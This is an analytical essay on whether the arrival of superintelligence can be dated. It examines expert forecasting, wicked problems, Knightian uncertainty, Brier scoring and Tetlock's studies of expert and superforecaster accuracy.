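# Can superintelligence be dated? Expert forecasting, wicked problems and the credibility of AI timelines

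## The argument that superintelligence cannot be dated

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that is far better than the best humans at almost all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but company executives, academics, forecasting groups and online prediction platforms publish estimates of when it, or some milestone on the way to it, will arrive. People plan careers, investments and laws around these estimates, which the field calls timelines.

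Forecasts differ widely. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to outdo top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Five months earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had reported that the median expert on its panel expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), if anything an easier milestone, in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100.

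Many people look at a gap of more than twenty years and conclude that nobody knows and the numbers are worthless. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. When superintelligence arrives is a wicked and highly uncertain question.
2. Experts forecast questions of that kind badly.
3. Published timelines rest on that kind of expert judgement.
4. So published timelines deserve little credence.

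"Wicked" here is a technical term that the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber used for a problem with no agreed formulation, no stopping rule and no repeatable trial.

### Who holds the premises, and how much follows

People have argued for years that experts are bad at predicting when superintelligence will arrive, and some of those who argue this take superintelligence very seriously. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a study guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, summarises an essay by Luke Muehlhauser, who held that predicting human-level AI is the sort of task at which research on prediction finds experts weak. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further, arguing that even someone who correctly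 foresees a technology may be unable to say what year it will arrive. Its example is the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939. Szilard was right about the chain reaction before anyone else, but he could not have known that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), makes the most developed case against numerical AI forecasts. It concerns the probability that AI will wipe out humanity, but much of its reasoning also applies to dating superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is induction, which means counting how often an event happened in a reference class of similar past cases, as car insurers do. The second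 is deduction from a trusted model, as when astronomers combine the physics of impacts with the observed frequency of small asteroids to estimate the risk from large ones. If neither is possible, the forecaster can offer a subjective judgement and ask people to trust it. For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor find no past event similar enough to count and no theory solid enough to deduce from, and they describe the remaining subjective estimates as "feelings dressed up as numbers". One of their examples does concern dates. Several attempts to predict how much computation AGI will need assume that it will need about as much as a human brain, and then assume a figure for the brain. Both assumptions are far less certain than anything in the asteroid calculation.

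The premise that timelines rest on expert judgement needs more defence than it usually gets, because many current timelines come from quantitative models rather than polls of experts. But these models also depend on judgement. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) extrapolates the length of software task that AI systems can complete, as measured by the research organisation METR. To turn that trend into a date, one must decide how long a task an AI has to manage before it can replace a company's programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo cut his median answer from three years of human work to one, citing the impressiveness of a single new model, Claude Opus 4.6. That revision may well have been sensible, but it was a judgement call that helped to move his date.

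Even if one grants all three premises, "little credence" could mean two quite different things. The strong conclusion is that timelines carry no information, so hearing a forecaster's date should not change your beliefs at all. The weak conclusion is that timelines carry some information, but forecasters should spread the probability over many more years. Bad forecasting is enough to support the weak conclusion. The strong one requires that experts do no better than someone who has never looked at the question, which does not follow from their forecasting badly.

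Most of the cautious literature reaches the weak conclusion. Muehlhauser's advice was to be confident neither that human-level AI will take less than thirty years nor that it will take more than a hundred. That is vague, but it still rules out certainty about either. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, judged none of the expert forecasts it covered especially reliable and concluded that they neither rule in nor rule out AGI arriving soon. Narayanan and Kapoor come closer to the strong conclusion, since they call the extinction forecasts "highly misleading" as a guide to policy. But they do not object to such forecasting as an academic exercise, and they allow that it may help companies.

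Neither conclusion implies that superintelligence is far away. People easily move from "nobody can date it" to "it will not be soon", but the second claim is itself a timeline. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, disputes the short forecasts with a different interpretation of how fast AI is speeding up AI research. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes them with data from inside OpenAI and Google showing that AI handles messy real work much less well than benchmark trends suggest. Both assume that evidence bears on the date. Someone who rejects that assumption cannot rely on their conclusions, and has no more basis for predicting 2050 than 2027.

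The argument also has a disputed corollary about forecasting done by AI or with its help. If human experts are poor at questions like this, the questions themselves may be hopeless, in which case an AI given the same thin evidence will fail too, perhaps with more confidence. Or the experts may fail because they are biased, inconsistent and short of time, which would be a reason to give the job to AI. In a later essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, lists this among the predictions that it says events have falsified or soon will. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that people running AI forecasting systems claim large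 profits on prediction markets, and it accepts their claims. Self-reported profits are weak evidence, though, and an election next month is much easier to forecast than the date of superintelligence.

### What the date is a date of

Two timelines can differ simply because they forecast different events. The idea of superintelligence goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected such a machine to design better ones. In 2014, Bostrom similarly defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Both definitions require a wide margin over humans across a broad range of abilities, but neither includes a test for determining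 the year in which a machine reached it.

Forecasters need something more definite, so they use substitutes. The AI Futures Project, whose members include Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, defines several of its milestones by what a company would be willing to give up.

| Milestone | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering (Kokotajlo and colleagues) |
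| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI (Lifland and colleagues) |
| AGI | AI matches humans across most cognitive work; each survey or platform sets its own threshold |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI matches or exceeds top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (Tadepalli) |
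| Superintelligence | AI far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |

SAR is narrow. A system could run an AI laboratory and still be bad at advising surgeons or at diplomacy. TED-AI is broad, but its definition lacks the word "far", so it sets a lower bar than superintelligence as Good and Bostrom understood it. Writers often ignore the difference. Tadepalli reads a forecast of TED-AI by the end of 2027 as a forecast of superintelligence. Zvi Mowshowitz, whose newsletter follows the field, uses "superintelligence" in one sentence to cover both SAR and TED-AI. He also lists other things people may mean when they talk about timelines, including the first large effects on the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and the death of everyone. The word's meaning has become even looser in American politics. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt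 AI Race Grow* notes that President Trump uses it as another name for AI in general.

The choice of milestone can shift a date by decades. The surveys Bostrom discusses in his book asked AI researchers about human-level AI, and the median respondent gave it an even chance of existing by 2040. The same surveys then asked how soon afterwards there would be "machine intelligence that greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". In aggregate, the researchers put the probability at 10% within two years and 75% within thirty. A reporter could therefore have accurately quoted two dates a generation apart from the same respondents. "Most professions" is also an easier standard than "virtually all domains", so the second question was strictly about something short of superintelligence.

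When forecasters mean the same milestone, their disagreement is real. Lifland and colleagues think SAR will likely arrive in 2027. Mowshowitz disagrees only modestly, putting the chance a little under 50%.

### Timelines as distributions

A serious timeline gives the probability that the milestone will have arrived by each date. If T is the arrival date, the timeline is the curve F(t) = P(T ≤ t), which never falls as t increases. The median is the date at which the curve reaches 50%. If the forecaster thinks the milestone may never arrive, the curve levels off below 100%.

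People mostly report the median of a forecast, which leaves out a lot of information. For example, two forecasters, Ann and Ben, might both give a median of ten years from now. Ann thinks that each year, if superintelligence has not yet arrived, it has the same chance of arriving, about 6.7%. Ben thinks the work will take about ten years, and his distribution is a bell curve centred on year ten with a standard deviation of three years.

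| Probability of arrival within | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 19% | 1% |
| 5 years | 29% | 5% |
| 10 years | 50% | 50% |
| 20 years | 75% | over 99.9% |

A government deciding whether it needs emergency legislation before the next election should treat Ann and Ben as holding opposite views, even though a newspaper would report that they agree. Ann's probability of superintelligence within three years is about nineteen times Ben's. She also gives a one in four chance that it will take more than twenty years, which Ben almost rules out. Anyone who accepts the weak sceptical conclusion is asking Ben to make his forecast more like Ann's, which would *raise* his probability for the near future as well as for the distant one.

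Even the word "prediction" can refer to different points on the curve. AI Impacts, a research group that collects forecasts about AI, points out that one person may "predict" the year by which human-level AI is more likely than not, while another "predicts" the year by which it is almost certain. In the surveys that Bostrom discusses, the median respondent gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Its failure to arrive by 2022 barely counts against people who gave it only a 10% chance. Headline writers tend to pick the early end. The headline of Croxton (2026), *'I was seriously wrong'*, published on the defence news site Defense One, included the claim that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". Ann could agree with that without changing her median.

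Many published timelines also carry a condition. Lifland and colleagues forecast SAR in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". To get from there to an unconditional probability one needs two further numbers, the chance that the condition holds and the chance of the milestone if it fails:

P(by 2028) = P(by 2028 | no slowdown) × P(no slowdown) + P(by 2028 | slowdown) × P(slowdown)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% probability if nobody slows down and 10% if somebody does, and thinks there is a 60% chance that nobody will. The unconditional probability is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 34%. A reader who overlooks the condition will think the forecast is 50%.

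Conditions also make a forecast harder to prove wrong. If companies or governments slow down, the conditional forecast no longer applies, and nobody will learn whether it was any good. People can also disagree about whether a slowdown was "substantial". Lifland and colleagues want the condition to fail, since they follow their forecast with a plea to pause or pace the development of the most advanced AI. If the plea succeeds, SAR may well not arrive in 2027, and critics who forgot the condition will count the forecast as wrong.

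### How to tell a good forecast from a bad one

The claim that experts forecast badly is a claim about their scores, so the scoring method matters. The most common measure is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the average of (p − o)² over all the questions, where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecaster who says 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Somebody who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens. Brier's original formula adds the squared errors for the event happening and for it not happening, which doubles every score, so 0.04 becomes 0.08 and 0.25 becomes 0.5. Some studies still use that scale, so a score of 0.3 may be decent in those studies but poor in others.

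The measure rewards honest forecasts. If the event's true probability is q, the expected score for saying p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where lower is better. The forecaster can't affect the second term, and the first is smallest when p equals q, so shading the number up or down makes the expected score worse.

A good score requires both calibration and discrimination. Forecasts are well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so about 30% of the events given a 30% chance should occur. Discrimination is giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in a town. A forecaster who says "30%" every morning has perfect calibration but no discrimination, and scores 0.21. A second forecaster says 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, and it rains on 90% of the days in the first group and 10%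 of those in the second. She is just as well calibrated, but she scores 0.09 because her forecasts separate days when rain is likely from days when it is not, which also helps people decide whether to carry an umbrella.

The example also shows why a score means little without a baseline. A third forecaster who scores 0.23 does better than the fence-sitter, who scores 0.25, but worse than the man who repeats the long-run average. The sceptic's premise about experts needs a baseline too, because experts may do worse than a simple statistical rule and still do better than the politicians and journalists who would otherwise be guessing.

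Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise that forecasts of very small probabilities are especially hard to evaluate. They imagine two forecasters who answer different sets of questions. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, and so exaggerates any risk smaller than that. It would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster gets the better Brier score. The number is that large partly because the two answer different questions, which adds noise that a shared list would remove. But they are right that no realistic track record could distinguish a forecaster who puts the chance of superintelligence next year at one in a thousand from one who puts it at one in a million. The problem does not apply to a forecaster who says 50%, because errors in the middle of the scale show up quickly.

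None of these methods works on a single event that has not happened yet. The formula requires a value for o, the outcome, and the arrival of superintelligence doesn't have one. A deadline would supply only one value. Suppose one forecaster gives a 50% chance of TED-AI before 2028, another gives 10%, and it does not arrive by then. They score 0.25 and 0.01, but the first may still have been right about the odds, since an event with a 50% chance fails to happen half the time. Researchers have tried to avoid the wait with reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it did as well as ordinary scoring on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, but forecasters who share a mistake can still predict one another's forecasts very well.

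A timeline's credibility therefore has to come from the record of the people or method behind it on questions that have already resolved, and that record is only useful to the extent that those questions resemble this one. If a forecaster with a superb record on elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, Narayanan and Kapoor would not change their minds about aliens, nor should anyone else. Dates for AI are easier to assess than the alien forecast or odds of extinction, because smaller milestones come first and people will be able to check who predicted them correctly. Even a good record on those milestones would be limited evidence about superintelligence. Tadepalli argues that evidence of AI speeding up AI research, however strong, is not evidence that the step from SAR to TED-AI will be quick, and the same limit applies to a forecaster's successes. Somebody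 who predicted the Automated Coder to the month would have shown skill at forecasting software engineering, but superintelligence involves every other field as well.

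## What makes a problem wicked, and whether superintelligence is one

Calling the arrival of superintelligence a wicked and highly uncertain question could mean any of four things: that nobody can agree on what the question is, that forecasters never get the feedback they would need to become good at answering it, that there are no past cases for estimating the odds, or that the world is so sensitive to small disturbances that no realistic amount of knowledge would help. Planners, psychologists, economists and meteorologists developed these ideas separately, and a question can look hopeless by one of these criteria but easy by another.

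### Problems with no finish line

Rittel and Webber described wicked problems in their 1973 paper, *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*. They wanted to explain why professions that had paved the streets and piped in clean water were failing at poverty and crime. They called problems like paving a street tame. Finding a checkmate in five moves is also tame, because the player knows exactly what the task is and can tell when she has done it. Poverty is wicked because people who blame low wages and people who blame bad schools are really working on different problems, and no single event would convince all of them that poverty had been solved.

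Four of Rittel and Webber's ten properties of wicked problems bear on prediction. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation and no stopping rule, so two people who forecast when it will end may be forecasting different events. Every attempt at a solution has lasting effects, because a city that builds a motorway cannot repeat the decade without it. And each wicked problem is essentially unique, so lessons from one may not carry over to the next.

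Rittel and Webber were writing about how hard wicked problems are to solve, which is a poor guide to how hard they are to forecast. Paying for pensions is among the most wicked policy problems, yet a statistician can predict the number of seventy-year-olds in 2046 quite accurately, because nearly all of them are alive and fifty now. Conversely, everybody agrees on what a company's share price means and when to check next Friday's, but hardly anybody can reliably predict whether it will go up or down.

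### Whether experience teaches anything

The psychologist Robin Hogarth used "wicked" in a different sense, to describe environments where feedback is missing, late or misleading. He argued that whether experience improves people's judgement depends on the feedback they get. Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015), a post on an education blog, gives his example of a kind environment, weather forecasting. Meteorologists know a lot about how weather systems develop, and they soon find out whether their forecasts were right. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) retells his example of a wicked environment, in which an early twentieth-century doctor's hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid kept coming true. He was spreading the disease himself, because he checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues and did not wash his hands between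 patients.

Prompt, accurate feedback is not enough if it comes from the wrong task. Brooker (2019), in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, quotes a later paper by Hogarth and two colleagues that divides inference into two settings, one where people acquire information and one where they apply it. An environment is kind when the two match. Someone who learns to drive in Arizona gets excellent feedback, but it will not prepare her for driving on ice.

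Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about expert intuition but mostly agreed. Klein had studied fire commanders who could sense that a building was about to collapse. As a young man, Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, felt sure he could tell who would do well, and then learned from the training school's results that his assessments were almost worthless. The two concluded that an expert's confidence is not a reliable guide, and that intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough to contain valid cues and the expert has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them.

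An environment can be regular even when individual outcomes are uncertain. In poker, for example, good players win more over time even though they lose many hands. Conditions can also differ between tasks within a single profession. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Intelligence analysts and finance professionals get plenty of feedback on short-term judgments but very little on long-term ones, which tends to leave them overconfident about the long term.

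Kahneman and Klein are much harsher about long-range political forecasts, which they place in a "zero-validity environment" along with predictions of individual share prices. Their main evidence is Philip Tetlock's finding that experts did no better at such forecasts than newspaper readers. They also ask the reader to imagine the twentieth century if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The thought experiment is a good one, but Tetlock's finding does not show that "the task is simply impossible". Experts would also do no better than novices if predictive cues existed but nobody had received the feedback needed to learn them.

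The two conditions apply to intuition, so formulas may still be useful where expert judgment is unreliable. Where cues are weak, a simple formula can beat chance by applying them consistently, which people are bad at. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared formulas with human judges, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the judges did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference.

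### Odds without past cases

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from what is now called Knightian uncertainty. He used "risk" for situations in which someone knows how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar cases, and "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to group with others. A champagne maker does not know which bottles will burst, but he knows roughly what share will, so he treats the loss as a fixed cost. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory has no group of similar cases from which to estimate his chances.

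An earlier chapter of Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* distinguishes three sources of probabilities: calculation, which works for dice; statistics, which work for house fires; and estimates, which are used for everything else and for which there is "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances". Narayanan and Kapoor use a similar list against AI forecasts, and Knight would have put superintelligence where they do, under estimates.

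He drew less drastic conclusions. He thought that nothing is absolutely unique, so the difference between statistics and estimates is one of degree. A forecaster who accepts a loose enough standard of similarity can always find some reference class, but she then has to judge how informative it is. Knight also pointed out that people can group cases by forecaster instead of by subject. Nobody can count past factory extensions just like this one, but the owner's colleagues can ask how often his judgement has been right in this general line of business. Forecasting tournaments now do this by scoring each forecaster's predictions. He also noted that for someone facing a single decision, it makes no practical difference whether the odds are measurable. The manufacturer still has to decide whether to build, and he will act on some estimate of his chances even if he is unwilling to write it down.

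### Ignorance that study can cure

Knight illustrates the difference between not knowing and not being able to know with an urn that contains red and black balls in a ratio of three to one. One man has counted the balls and another has not. The first puts the probability of drawing a red ball at 75%, while the second can do no better than 50%.

The man who hasn't counted the balls can expect a Brier score of (0.5 − 0.75)² + (0.75 × 0.25), which is 0.0625 + 0.1875, or 0.25. Counting them would eliminate the 0.0625 but not the 0.1875, which comes from the draw itself. Statisticians call the removable part epistemic uncertainty and the rest aleatory. But the boundary between them depends on what people can measure. As Knight recognised, somebody who could track every ball and the movement of the hand would have no uncertainty left.

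Weather is the best-studied case of a limit that measurement may never overcome. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the usual two-week figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. If a forecast starts with an error e₀, then after t days the error is

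e(t) = e₀ × 2^(t/5)

On this formula, halving the starting error adds five days of useful forecasts, and cutting it to a tenth adds almost seventeen. These gains are small for the improvement in instruments they require, but each further halving adds another five days. Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors at small scales grow faster than errors at large ones, so each improvement in detail adds less time than the one before. If the first adds five days, the next two and a half, and so on, the total can never exceed ten. More recent work fits Lorenz's argument better. Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that cutting today's starting errors to a tenth would extend forecasting skill in the mid-latitudes to only about fifteen days in total.

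This two-week limit still holds in practice, but it is now disputed and looks less secure as a law of nature. Vonich and Hakim took GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, and worked backwards from the weather in 2020 to find the starting conditions that would have predicted it best. Across 732 starting times, their adjustments cut the error at ten days by 86% on average. In a smaller set of longer runs, the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days. Because the method relies on knowing the later weather, it shows that such starting conditions exist, but not that anyone could find them in time. The adjustments may also have compensated for errors in GraphCast itself, since the same starting conditions reduced the error by at most 21% in a different model. In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) kept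 the starting conditions fixed, adjusted GraphCast instead, and got a similar improvement.

The limit also applies only to the weather on particular days. Averages can often be predicted much further ahead than details. We can predict today that January in Seattle will be wetter than July, even though we can't predict whether it will rain there on a given afternoon next January.

### The same ideas on five cases

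| Case | Is the practical problem wicked? | Feedback for forecasters | Past cases to count | Limit on predictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | No, checkmate settles it | Fast and accurate | Millions of recorded games | Too many lines of play to calculate |
| Tomorrow's weather | No, though flood defence is | Daily | Decades of daily records | About two weeks for a particular day |
| An election | Governing is, counting votes is not | Clear, but years apart | Dozens, under changing conditions | No fixed limit known, but polls lose value with distance |
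| A pandemic's course | Yes | Weekly, though changes in testing distort it | Very few | Small errors in the growth rate compound |
| The price of solar panels | Making them cheaper is not, replacing fossil fuels is | Frequent | Decades of prices, and many other mass-produced goods | None known, but the trend could break |

Only chess and next-day weather forecasting clearly meet both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. A veteran election forecaster may have seen only ten presidential contests over a career, which is a tiny sample.

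The pandemic is hard to forecast on nearly every count. If one epidemiologist thinks cases are doubling every three days and another thinks every four, the first expects 32 times as many cases after sixty days. Long before then, people will have read the frightening forecast and stayed at home, which will make it too high. Even so, a forecast of next week's hospital numbers can be quite good, because most of the people who will be in hospital by then have already caught the disease.

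Forecasters can sometimes predict a trend without understanding how it will come about. The price of solar panels, for example, has fallen by roughly a fifth each time the total number ever made has doubled. Someone could have forecast later prices by extending that trend, without knowing which factory or which chemist would make the next improvement. Climate policy remained just as wicked a problem while prices fell.

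### Where superintelligence falls

Deciding what to do about superintelligence is a wicked problem in Rittel and Webber's sense. Predicting when it will arrive is a narrower problem, and it is wicked mainly because people disagree about what would count as superintelligence. Forecasters can avoid most of this disagreement by choosing a milestone that can be tested, as the AI Futures Project did, but then they are forecasting something short of superintelligence.

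Superintelligence will also arrive at most once, so forecasters have no past arrivals to count. This is Knight's point about unique events, but both of his remedies are still available, though less reliable than an insurer's tables. Forecasters can use looser reference classes, such as how long other technologies took, and readers can check how well the forecaster has done on related questions.

Feedback is a worse problem because it comes late and, until superintelligence arrives, can only show that a predicted date was too early. We know that a forecast of 2010 was wrong, but we won't know whether a forecast of 2100 is just as wrong until superintelligence arrives or the century ends. Each year without superintelligence is real evidence against the early dates, but forecasters who learn only from such years will conclude that predictions of superintelligence are always premature, and they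 will keep believing this until it arrives. Intermediate milestones help because they can also show that people who expected slow progress were wrong, but practice at predicting them only partly meets Hogarth's matching condition.

Some forecasts change their own outcome. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a public forecast can still be correct if the forecaster can allow for people's reaction and that reaction varies smoothly with the forecast. Suppose the chance of superintelligence within five years is 80% if nobody is worried, but worry leads to pauses in development, so that publishing a probability p reduces the chance to 0.8 − 0.6p. Publishing 80% would reduce the chance to 32% and make the forecaster look alarmist, whereas publishing 50% would reduce it to exactly 50%, making the forecast correct.

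A race is harder to deal with. Suppose investors pay for the necessary computers only if forecasters give at least a 50% chance of success, and the true chance is 70% with the money and 20% without it. Then a forecast of 70% would be correct if published, and so would a forecast of 20%. Forecasters can't use the evidence to choose between them, and whichever they publish will look well judged afterwards, as the doctor's hunches about typhoid did. The effect is probably weaker in practice, because real investors and governments respond to many things besides published timelines. But Lifland and colleagues' plea for a slowdown makes sense only if published timelines have some effect.

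The sceptic has much less evidence about physical limits on prediction. Nobody has measured how fast errors grow in forecasts of technology, as meteorologists have for the atmosphere. If superintelligence depends on a few unpredictable people and decisions, such as one conceptual breakthrough or one president's choice, it resembles the history that Kahneman and Klein thought nobody could foresee. It is more like solar panels if it comes mostly from many small additions of computing power, money and routine engineering. Researchers often measure computing power, spending and test scores, and all three have risen fairly smoothly, which favours the comparison with solar panels, at least for the near future.

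Exponential growth, which ruins weather forecasts, would then help the forecaster. If some measure of capability doubles at a steady rate, a forecaster who underestimates the level needed for superintelligence by a factor of eight will predict it only three doublings too early. But this assumes that superintelligence lies somewhere on that scale and that the rate holds. Kahneman and Klein require that changing conditions be unlikely to make a formula obsolete, and AI that does AI research is a very large change in conditions.

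Premise 1 is right that the question is highly uncertain and that forecasters face a wicked learning environment. Nobody has had the practice that would justify trusting their gut about the date, however much they know about AI. The premise fails if it means that nobody can reduce the uncertainty. Forecasters disagree partly about how much AI is *already* speeding up AI research, which companies could measure and publish. Other questions, such as whether a government will order a pause in 2028, depend more on chance.

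## How well experts predict complex systems

Premise 2 is that experts forecast wicked, uncertain questions badly, and people who defend it usually cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Between 1984 and 2004, Tetlock collected experts' predictions about politics and economics and checked them against what happened. As Tetlock and Gardner recall in *Superforecasting*, newspapers reduced his results to the joke that the average expert was about as accurate as a chimpanzee throwing darts. Since then, Tetlock and others have tested forecasters on other subjects, over longer ranges and with better methods. Some of these forecasters did much better than chance.

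### Tetlock's experts and the chimpanzee

Tetlock published his results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). They drew on about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, according to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014). In *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, Gardner and Tetlock (2011) describe the experts as anonymous volunteers whose work involved some forecasting, among them economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists.

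Most questions offered three possible outcomes, and the expert divided ten points between them. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, gives the example of economic growth, which could be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a 2019 review by Luke Muehlhauser, reports that each expert answered questions about four countries, two inside their field and two outside it. This let Tetlock compare specialists with clever, well-informed outsiders, whom he called dilettantes.

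He also compared them with mechanical forecasters. The "chimpanzee" gave every outcome the same probability, an extrapolation rule predicted more of the same, and formal statistical models made fuller use of past data. The average expert did slightly better than the chimpanzee and slightly worse than the extrapolation rule, and the statistical models did best. LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter summary of the book, adds that specialists did about as well as dilettantes, though the experts beat undergraduates.

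It seems odd that people who had studied a subject for years could barely beat a chimpanzee. The Brier score helps to explain it, because it splits into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination

Uncertainty depends only on the questions, so it is the same for everyone who answers them. A chimpanzee that gives each of three outcomes a one-third chance has no calibration error and no discrimination, like the forecaster who says "30%" about rain every morning. A human forecaster therefore beats the chimpanzee only if her discrimination is larger than her calibration error. Open Philanthropy's review reproduces both numbers from Tetlock's book, and the last column here shows the difference between them.

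| Forecasts | Calibration error | Discrimination | Margin over the chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, 1 to 2 years ahead | 0.023 | 0.027 | +0.004 |
| Experts, mostly 3 to 5 years ahead | 0.026 | 0.021 | −0.005 |
| Dilettantes, 1 to 2 years ahead | 0.024 | 0.023 | −0.001 |
| Dilettantes, mostly 3 to 5 years ahead | 0.020 | 0.021 | +0.001 |

The margins are a rough reconstruction, but they fit what Tetlock reported. Experts' forecasts one or two years ahead explained about 16% of the variation in outcomes, while the chimpanzee's explained none. The experts lost most of this advantage because their stated probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points. Much of this error was overconfidence. According to a review of *Superforecasting*, about 15% of the events that experts gave little or no chance happened anyway, and about 27% of the events they considered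 certain did not.

The chimpanzee line fairly summarizes the average across all experts and questions, but it hides how much the results varied. Experts beat chance most easily one year ahead, and their accuracy fell close to chance at three to five years. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) notes that experts had trouble beating simple extrapolation on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. It adds that the 2005 results can't show that forecasting beyond five years is futile, because they include no data on it. Tetlock and Gardner complain that people took the 2005 study to mean that all expert forecasts are useless, which they call "nonsense".

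Muehlhauser had heard that experts' accuracy fell towards chance on forecasts beyond five years, and he expected a bigger drop than the one in the table, where discrimination falls from 0.027 to 0.021. Both descriptions are right, because the experts did so little better than chance that a small decline was enough to erase their advantage.

In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins reports the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that Tetlock's test was hard on experts. Specialists look best on questions that they find easy and the public finds difficult, and Tetlock had little reason to ask those. Caplan has a point about experts in general, but his objection doesn't help much with superintelligence, because specialists disagree about its date.

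### Foxes and hedgehogs

Tetlock looked for what the better forecasters had in common. In *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the opening chapter of his book, he concludes that experts' style of thinking matters far more than their opinions. Their politics, qualifications and access to secret information made little difference. He described two styles, using names borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs explain most things with one big idea and are very sure of themselves. Foxes, who forecast better, draw on many sources, say "however" a lot and prefer probabilities to certainties.

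Random guessing clearly beat the hedgehogs. The foxes narrowly beat random guessing and sometimes the extrapolation rule. LeCompte reports that hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range questions in their own field. They were also worse at learning from mistakes. Tetlock used Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, to calculate how much each expert should have changed their mind after a failed forecast. Foxes made 59% of that change and hedgehogs only 19%.

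Open-mindedness can also distort forecasts. When Tetlock asked experts to imagine detailed scenarios, each scenario came to seem likelier, until the probabilities they gave to rival futures added up to well over 100%. The more open-minded foxes were more prone to this than the hedgehogs. Readers of any vivid, month-by-month story about how superintelligence arrives therefore have good reason to be wary of their own sense of how likely it is.

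### What selection, training and teamwork added

Tetlock's experts worked alone and without training, and most had no verified record of accuracy. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US intelligence research agency, started a tournament to find out how much better forecasters could do. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, five teams and a control group gave probabilities for hundreds of questions, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anybody in 2013. Most questions were about events more than a month but less than a year ahead, and the organisers chose ones where a reasonable answer would fall between 10% and 90%. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won the tournament.

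The project's most famous method was to select the most accurate 2% of its volunteers, call them superforecasters and have them work together. AI Impacts reports that about 70% of them kept their status from one year to the next. If they had merely been lucky, their scores would have slipped back towards the average. Across all the volunteers, the correlation between one year's performance and the next was 0.65, which is high for people answering new questions each time.

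Training improved accuracy less than selecting superforecasters did, but it cost very little. Tetlock and colleagues estimate the gain at 8 to 12% for training and 25 to 40% for selection. The project randomly assigned some volunteers to a short course in probability, so the training result is easier to trust than a comparison between people who chose to take a course and people who did not.

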